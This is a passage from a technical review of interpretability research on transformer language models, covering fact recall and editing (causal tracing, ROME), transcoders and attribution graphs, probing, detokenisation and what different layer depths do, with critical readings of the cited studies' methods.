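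An attention map would barely show this. In a text of 500 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.002, so "colour" doesn't stand out. The unit responds because many small contributions add up in the same direction, so setting small weights to zero to tidy up the map would remove the evidence.

Gibson checked the approximation against the six heads' actual contributions to each unit on 1,000 web texts, always with "the" as the current token. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10% unexplained if the estimates had the right scale and average, so some estimates are too high or too low overall. For example, they are too low for the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words.

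The test shows that the heads deliver a summary of the text and that the weights predict that summary well. It doesn't show how much of a unit's activation comes from the summary, because the unit also receives the current token and the output of the other six heads. The method works only for the first layer of a model that adds position vectors to its input. In Llama and Qwen, which rotate queries and keys instead, a head's preference for one token over another can vary with position, so $\text{pos}_i$ and $c(t_i)$ can no longer be separated.

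### Does the token or its context decide when the nonlinearity matters?

If context enters the hidden units, it may also determine when their nonlinearity matters. In the preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced the feed-forward network with its best linear approximation, one layer at a time. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised perplexity by 1.6% in layer 8 and by 12.3% in layer 23, the last (counting from 0). In GPT-2 Large, the increase was at most 3.7% for any layer. The Pythia models depended more on their nonlinearity, and replacing the network in the first layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter version raised perplexity by 513%.

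Balogh then measured how much the replacement increased the prediction error at each position, and trained simple classifiers to predict where the linear function was an adequate replacement. One classifier received the whole input to the network. Another received only the token's original input vector, and a third used what remained after subtracting that vector, which Balogh treats as the context's contribution. The table shows results for GPT-2 Medium on 50,000 tokens. The score is the chance that a classifier correctly ranks two positions, one where the linear function was adequate and one where it wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

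| What the classifier sees | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Layer 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole input | 0.536 | 0.579 | 0.609 |
| Token part | 0.533 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| Context part | 0.538 | 0.575 | 0.605 |
| Type of token | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.607 |

The table supports a much weaker claim than Balogh's conclusion that the decision depends on context and not on the token. All the classifiers perform close to chance, and the context part beats the token part by only 0.007 in layer 12 and 0.038 in layer 23. A classifier given only the type of token did at least as well as the context part in all three layers.

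The way Balogh set up the task may explain part of this. Balogh normally split the positions into two groups at the median increase in error, which was only 0.003 in layer 12. Positions with increases of 0.002 and 0.004 therefore fell into opposite groups, although the difference is negligible. The context part also still contains information about the token, because earlier feed-forward networks process the token at its own position and add the result there, and subtracting the input vector doesn't remove it.

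A second experiment is better evidence against a fixed rule for each token. Balogh listed 221 tokens with a high average increase in layer 12 and checked them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared there, only 47 still had a high average, and the correlation between the old and new averages was 0.04. Some of this decline is inevitable, because Balogh chose the tokens with the highest averages, some of which came from as few as ten occurrences. It is also unclear how many ordinary tokens would have passed the same threshold in the new articles.

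In the study, whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of", had almost no correlation with the measured increase in error (0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23). It did correlate with the direction that the classifier learned, with values between 0.18 and 0.62 across layers, but that correlation does not show that function words need the nonlinearity.

Replacing feed-forward layers with linear functions raises perplexity only slightly. This is useful for contribution maps, because a linear function's output can be divided among tokens without any special rule. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a linear replacement could lose a layer's ability to recall many rare facts and the layer would still look nearly linear by this measure.

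### Tokens that reach the network almost alike

The network can only distinguish inputs that differ enough. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) put pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or the years 1847 and 1851, into otherwise identical sentences. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama-type model, the two tokens' representations stayed close together through most layers.

Suppose the network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $L$. If the inputs are $\delta$ apart and the right outputs are $C$ apart, at least one output must be wrong by

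$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}$$

or more, whenever this number is positive. With a distance of 0.2, a factor of 5 and targets 10 apart, the outputs can be at most 1 apart, so one of them misses by at least 4.5. Adding hidden units doesn't help unless they also increase $L$.

The bound is sound, but the measured distances don't show how often it matters, because the network receives a normalised representation, and normalising can turn a small distance between two short vectors into a large one. Jaiswal and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that a difference erased by the middle layers is lost for good, since for most pairs the distance grew again in the last layers. When two sentences are identical except for one token, a model can't recover a difference it has completely erased, so the difference must have survived in a form that plain distance understates.

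### Recalling a fact

The recall of "Seattle" brings these pieces together, because the model has to combine "Space" with "Needle", supply facts about the landmark, and pick the city out of everything it knows. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the place where this happens in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of interchange intervention and runs the model three times:

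1. In a normal run, they store all the internal vectors.
2. In a second run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In a third run, they add the same noise but restore a stored vector at one position, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the representation of the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring the components at that token separately raised it by at most 6.6 points for feed-forward networks and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

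Meng and colleagues then restored early representations while keeping the later feed-forward networks at that token in their damaged state. The restored representations lost their effect, which didn't happen when attention was kept damaged instead. The early representations thus help only if feed-forward networks in the middle layers can process them. The researchers conclude that these networks recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

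In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined the same model and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To see what the model had recalled, they used the representation of the subject's last token to rank the vocabulary and took the top 50 words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Ignoring common words, the share of the top 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to almost 50%.

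Setting the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward networks to zero at this position reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The first figure may be too high, since zeroing ten networks in a row can put a model into an unfamiliar state. Even so, the large difference is consistent with results from causal tracing, which damages the model in a different way.

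Knockouts showed when the information reaches the end of the prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", this would give the following order:

1. Early feed-forward networks add words related to the landmark to the representation of its last token.
2. The last position reads the other words in the prompt, which show that the question is about a place. Blocking this step lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.
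3. In the middle and upper layers, the last position reads the landmark's last token and obtains "Seattle". Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%.

In GPT-2 XL, the attention output at the last position had the model's answer as its top word in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. The feed-forward output did for 31.3%. The answer therefore comes mainly, but not only, through attention.

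Attention also transforms the information it moves. Just before a head delivered the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the head's value and output matrices must have raised its rank. For 30.2% of these deliveries in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose matrices connect the subject's token directly with the answer. Attention heads therefore seem to store some facts, or parts of them.

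Attention and feed-forward networks may have different roles in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. The account above is therefore a hypothesis to test in Qwen3-8B.

### Why the location of a fact doesn't show where to edit it

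Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the network's output matrix $W$ as a memory in which a vector of hidden-unit activations $k$ retrieves an output $Wk$ (with column vectors). To make the Space Needle's activations $k_*$ retrieve a vector $v_*$ that leads to "Paris", ROME changes the output for any activations $k$ by

$$\Delta(k) = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

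The matrix $C$ describes how activations vary in ordinary text. For the Space Needle, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes exactly $v_*$. For a subject with very different activations, the fraction is close to 0, so the output barely changes. This method treats the whole pattern of activations as the key, not a single unit.

On a standard test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer for 22.2% of them before editing with ROME and 99.8% after. But ordinary training of a single layer on the new statement reached 99.6%, so we can't conclude from this score that ROME found where the fact is stored.

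In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether an edit works better in the layer where causal tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one in several layers. They scored each edit by how much it increased the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The table shows how much of the variance in this score each factor explains.

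| Factor | Variance explained (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Layer edited | 94.7 |
| Tracing result for that fact and layer | 1.6 |
| Both | 94.8 |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers people usually edit, but the edits still succeeded.

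The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, measures of success and models, so the high scores can't fully explain it.

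They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Their result removes an argument for the localisation but leaves the tracing evidence in place. An edit can override a fact without touching where the model stores it, for instance by adding a strong signal for "Paris" in a later layer. A successful edit in layer 6 shows that editing layer 6 can change the answer, but editing many other layers can change it too.

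### Replacing the network with sparser units

Causal tracing can point to the feed-forward networks at "Needle", but it can't show what their units computed there. The units themselves may be hard to label if each responds to several things. A *transcoder* is a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward network with many more hidden units, of which only a few are active at a time. If $T(z)$ is its output and $a_u$ the activation of unit $u$, its training typically minimises

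$$\|\text{FFN}(z) - T(z)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_u |a_u|$$

The first term rewards accurate imitation, and the second penalises activity. Unlike a transcoder, a *sparse autoencoder* learns to reproduce the vector it receives. It can therefore help describe what a representation contains, while a transcoder also shows how the new units turn the network's input into its output.

Researchers at Anthropic used transcoders in 2025 to build *attribution graphs*. Each node is an active unit at one position, and each link shows how much one unit adds to another's input. In a graph for our example, paths could lead from two units at "Needle", one for landmarks and one for Seattle, to a unit at the last position that promotes "Seattle".

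The links are easy to calculate because the method, like DecompX, holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisors fixed. If a single head carries information from unit $s$ at position $j$ to unit $t$ at position $i$, the link has the strength

$$a_s\;\alpha_{ij}\;\frac{(v_s\, W_V W_O)\cdot k_t}{\rho}$$

where $v_s$ is what unit $s$ writes, $k_t$ is what unit $t$ responds to, and $\rho$ combines the divisors, with their learned factors folded into the matrices. With an activation of 4, an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1.5 for the last factor, the link adds 3 to the input of unit $t$. With a weight of 0.1, it would add only 0.6. The graph takes the weight of 0.5 as given, so it can't explain why the head attended to "Needle" in the first place.

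The imitation is also imperfect. If a transcoder explains 90% of the variance in the network's output, the part it misses still has a typical length of about 32% of the output's variation, because length grows with the square root of variance. These errors can build up when transcoders replace the networks in many layers. An attribution graph can include the missing part as an extra node for each layer and position. This makes the totals correct, but the extra nodes have no labels, so any path that leads back to one ends without an explanation. Before relying on a graph, one should check how much of the answer's score comes from these nodes, and whether suppressing the main units in the original model changes its prediction as the graph implies.

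Labels for transcoder units have the same problem as labels for ordinary units if they are based only on the top examples. The ordinary units are also worth looking at first, because they have no reconstruction error and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that they are almost as readable as the learned replacements.

### Explaining the attention weights too

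Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended attribution graphs to the attention scores. If the representations at both positions are sums of readable parts $f_a$ and $g_b$, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b (f_a W_Q)\cdot(g_b W_K)$$

This again treats the normalisation divisors as fixed, and in Llama or Qwen the matrices must include the rotation for the two positions. In one pair, the part at the last position might represent a request for a place, and the part at "Needle" might represent a landmark. If this pair adds 3 to the score and all the other pairs together subtract 0.5, the match between the request and the landmark explains why the score is high.

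With 40 active parts at each position, a single attention score has 1,600 terms, one for each pair of parts, and a model computes a score for every head and every pair of positions. Because only differences between scores affect the attention weights, the best way to explain why a head attended more to "Needle" than to "downtown" is to break the difference between their two scores into terms.

Lee and colleagues (2026) split attention scores for the same purpose but without a transcoder, so their method avoids the reconstruction error. However, it covers only the features that researchers choose in advance.

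## What happens at which depth

The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Layer 16 is the last layer of the Wikipedia model whose hidden units the students labelled, but it comes before the halfway point in Qwen3-8B. Researchers therefore often express depth as a fraction of the model's total layers, which makes models easier to compare. Even then, two ways of measuring the same process can place it at very different depths.

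### Ways to compare layers

| Method | What it measures at each layer | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Probing*: train a small classifier on the representations | Whether a simple function can recover a property, such as part of speech | Whether the model uses the property |
| *Early decoding* (the logit lens): apply the model's output matrix before the last layer | Which word the representation is closest to predicting | Information in a different form from that of the last layer |
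| Skipping a layer, or swapping it with its neighbour | How much the prediction depends on the layer or on the order | Work that other layers can take over |
| Plotting attention or contributions by depth | Which positions the heads read from | What later layers do with the information |

### Information that a probe finds and the model doesn't use

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. One encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other encodes the same for the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", a probe can read "plural" from the subject coordinate without error. But if the output vectors for "is" and "are" differ only in the nearest-noun coordinate, the model outputs "is" because "cabinet" is singular.

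Something similar may happen in real models. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 23 of the 24 "told" sentences but only 14 of the 24 "promised" sentences, where guessing would give 12. A linear probe recovered the right person every time.

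The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lu and colleagues report the best result over all layers and five combinations of token positions. For a 40-layer model, that means about 200 classifiers and only 48 sentences. The two types of sentence also differ only in the main verb. If the subject always came first among the two candidates, a probe could succeed by distinguishing verbs like "promise" from verbs like "tell", without any information about who leaves. Lu and colleagues guard against this by also testing the probe on verbs missing from its training examples.

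### Grammar before meaning in BERT

The best-known account of depth comes from BERT and is now history. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight tasks, from parts of speech to coreference, without changing BERT itself. One of their measures gives the probe a weighted mixture of all layers and reports the average layer number under the learned weights. The other adds layers one at a time. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in the probe's score from adding layer $\ell$, then

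$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \Delta_\ell}$$

If a task scores 80 before any context, 88 with layer 1 and 90 with layer 2, then layer 1 adds 8 points and layer 2 adds 2. The task's expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2.

Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference. But their results differed on which layers mattered most. In the 24-layer BERT, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the model resolves many easy cases in the early layers using shallow cues. For some tasks that depend on meaning, the information was spread over nearly all layers.

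This order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that "he" smoked, so its role in the sentence's meaning was settled before the simpler matter of what type of name it was.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the results but disputed the explanation. Some tasks involve words that are further apart, and distance alone can raise the expected layer. Grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names at every distance they measured, but the order reversed when long dependencies were compared with short names. They could obtain 196 different orders of seven tasks by varying the mix of distances. Supporting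 the claim that grammar comes before meaning therefore requires examples matched for distance.

Newer evidence supports part of the old account. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They compared about 2,000 pairs of sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, and sentences with their paraphrases. Their similarity score measures whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have partners that are neighbours in the other, from 0 for unrelated sets to 1 for a perfect match.

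Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity from the central layers until almost the end, which fits the idea that meaning takes several layers to build. When Acevedo and colleagues kept the tokens in order, sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every depth, so grammatical similarity persists in the layers where paraphrases are also similar. The high early scores don't show that the model analyzes grammar early, because the vectors of single words already reflect their parts of speech, and comparing these vectors in order is enough to match sentences with the same grammar.

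### Representations become more specific to their context

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured contextualisation without a classifier. A word's *self-similarity* in a layer is the average cosine similarity between its representations in different sentences. It is 1 if context does not change the word's representation.

Self-similarity has to be compared with a baseline, because in some layers all representations point in similar directions. A self-similarity of 0.95 suggests little contextualisation if random words have an average cosine similarity of 0, but a great deal if that average is 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words. After this correction, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers of BERT and GPT-2 and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the" and "of" varied most across contexts,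 although they don't have many meanings.

A few large coordinates can create the shared direction, just as massive activations make the first tokens of different texts look alike. Subtracting a baseline doesn't recover the differences that these coordinates hide.

Ethayarajh's most striking figure is that a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations, on average, in any layer. This figure is doubtful. According to the printed formula, $n$ vectors of equal length with an average cosine of $c$ have a share of at least

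$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}$$

In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than that. A single fixed vector should therefore explain more than 60% of the squared length of a word's representations, unless their lengths differ a lot. Ethayarajh reports about 30% before the correction, probably because the calculation first subtracted the mean, as standard software does. For example, the fixed vector (1, 0) explains 80% of the squared length of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), but subtracting the mean removes exactly this part. If the mean was subtracted, the reported figure describes how the representations vary around their average, not how well a fixed vector could replace them.

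### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenisers often split words into pieces that mean little by themselves. Llama 2, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *detokenisation*, a model combines such pieces into a representation of the whole word, usually at the last piece.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours. The probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. The token information might instead survive in a form that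 probes trained on ordinary tokens can't read. The researchers also used the drop to list each model's implicit vocabulary. In Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% for Llama 3.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the whole word directly. In Llama 2 7B, they inserted the representation of a word's last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the pieces 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, no layer worked. They also split words that normally have one token, such as "cats", and checked whether the last piece's representation was closest to the original word's input vector. This test succeeded most often at layer 15, over 80% of the time. The whole word therefore appears about a fifth or almost half of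 the way up the same model, depending on the words and the test.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that attention first gathers the pieces of a split word and feed-forward networks then supply the whole word. When they removed only the feed-forward outputs that decoded to the whole word, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. This test is partly circular, because they used the same kind of decoding to choose the outputs and to judge the result. A test on country names is more convincing. With the names split in two, the model gave the right capital 88% of the time. Removing the selected outputs reduced this to 41%, and removing the same number of random outputs reduced it to 74%.

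Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used interchange interventions to separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward block. They paired a split that Llama 2 7B handles well, such as "po" + "or", with one it handles badly, such as "err" + "or". The last pieces are identical, so any difference must come through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) from the good run into the bad one closed 53% of the gap. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed 1% and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%.

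The same division of labour held in twelve models, within the first 6% to 30% of layers. Busigin and Pinter also claim that the feed-forward network doesn't look words up, because scaling its output changed the result smoothly. But scaling a looked-up vector would also change the result smoothly, so this test can't show whether the network looks words up.

### Deleting and swapping layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages of processing. In the first, models "integrate local context to convert raw token representations into coherent entities", as quoted in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). The second stage builds up features of these entities and of the task. In the third, around the middle of the model, representations start to move towards possible next words. The last stage sharpens the prediction by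 removing features that are no longer useful.

Part of the evidence comes from deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours. If the layers add $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the representation $x$, the two orders give

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + f_2(x) + f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big)$$

Swapping two adjacent layers changes the output little if neither depends much on what the other adds. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in eight models and found that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the first and last layers did the most harm, and changes to the middle layers did little.

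This is good evidence that neighbouring middle layers do similar or independent work, but weaker evidence for exactly four stages, because the boundaries between stages rest on several measures that change gradually. Self-repair can also make a deleted layer look less important than it was. Average accuracy, like perplexity, can hide the loss of rare facts.

### Whether later layers compose or refine

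If a model uses its depth to reason in steps, later layers should build on results from earlier ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found little sign of this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Layers in the second half added much less relative to the representation they received, and skipping one of them had much less effect on the computations in later layers and on the prediction. The models didn't seem to combine intermediate results at greater depth when questions needed more steps.

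The relative size of a layer's output is the weakest evidence in this case, because representations in pre-norm models tend to grow. Suppose the input vector has length 1 and every layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. Layer 4 then receives a vector of length 2 and adds one half as long, while layer 36 receives a vector of length 6 and adds one only a sixth as long. The relative size falls only because the total grows. This problem doesn't affect the skipping experiments in the same way, because they measure the effect of removing a layer, but a change of fixed size still matters less to later layers once the representation is long.

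Later layers can do more than refine. In Llama-3-70B, the second of the two lookbacks, between layers 52 and 56 of 80, builds on the result of the first. Csordás and colleagues' result still suggests that such steps are uncommon or affect too few tokens to show up in an average.

### The middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) tested representations from each layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying, grouping and retrieving texts. Middle layers often did better than the last one. Later layers are still useful because a causal model has to turn the information it has gathered into a prediction of the next word, but a vector suited to this can be worse at describing the whole text.

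In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) propose that models mix information broadly in the early layers, compress it in the middle layers while mixing less, and refine it selectively in the final layers. Compression here means that a few directions account for most of the variation among a text's representations. They trace this compression to the first token's massive activations and prove that such activations must produce it.

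A small calculation shows why. If the first of 64 tokens has a representation of length 1,000 and the others have length 10, one direction accounts for at least

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 63 \cdot 10^2} \approx 99.4\%$$

of the total squared length. The other 63 tokens could point in 63 different directions without changing this much. The measured compression can therefore come from a single token, and it doesn't by itself show that the model has condensed what it knows about the text. An average over all positions has the same weakness, because the first token would make it nearly identical for every text. It is safer to repeat both calculations without the sinks.

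Training can also change how much the middle layers attend to the context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in four subjects, with either eight documents on the subject or none. They then gave all models documents that supported the right answer. For each head, they added up the attention weights from the answer to the documents, and took the highest total in each layer. These totals were higher in the models trained with documents, mainly in the middle layers.

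Uzunoglu and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the context. The head with the highest total shows little about the other heads, and if the documents come first in the prompt, that total may include an attention sink. Their other experiments support the interpretation better. Models trained with more relevant documents did better with helpful documents but worse with misleading ones or with none. Training only the attention heads made the models more vulnerable to misleading documents than training only the feed-forward networks did.

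### Depth as a fraction of the whole

| Finding | Model | Layers | Share of depth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces of a word join, by intervention | Twelve models | | 6–30 |
| Model can repeat a word from its last piece | Llama 2 7B | 5–7 of 32 | 16–22 |
| Last piece is closest to the whole word's input vector | Llama 2 7B | 15 of 32 | 47 |
| Largest improvements in probes for grammar and meaning | BERT-large | 1–7 of 24 | 4–29 |
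| Highest mixture weights in the same probes | BERT-large | 9–20 of 24 | 38–83 |
| Information for retrieving a linked item gathers | gemma-2-2b-it | 16–18 of 26 | 62–69 |
| Position in the order gives way to the word itself | Llama-3-70B | 52–56 of 80 | 65–70 |
| First token has massive activations | Qwen3-8B | 7–35 of 36 | 19–97 |

The accounts agree most closely that early layers combine nearby tokens and the last layers prepare the output. The two findings about retrieval are also at similar fractions of model depth, though they come from different tasks. "The middle" is much less clearly defined. Massive activations appear in nearly all of Qwen3-8B's layers, so they can't explain why one particular middle layer gives the best representations.

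Changing the method can shift the depth of a result more than changing the model does. The two measures for BERT hardly overlap. In Lu and colleagues' preliminary interventions on instruction-tuned models, the layer identified by early decoding was about ten layers above the one identified by probing.

BERT is also a poor guide to the upper layers of causal models. Its final layers recover a masked word at that word's own position, while a causal model's final layers have to replace information about the current word with a prediction of the next. A probe's accuracy can therefore fall in the late layers because of what the model has to output, without any loss of understanding.

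Relative depth works well for some comparisons. Tenney and colleagues found that the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT handle most tasks at about the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues trained linear functions to turn a smaller model's representations into a larger one's, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that larger models spread similar work over more layers. Joining the pieces of a word seems to be an exception. According to Busigin and Pinter, the number of layers this takes depends more on how a model encodes position than on its size. It takes one to five layers in models that rotate queries and keys, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each position. A process that takes three layers occupies 19% of a 16-layer model but only 4% of an 80-layer one.
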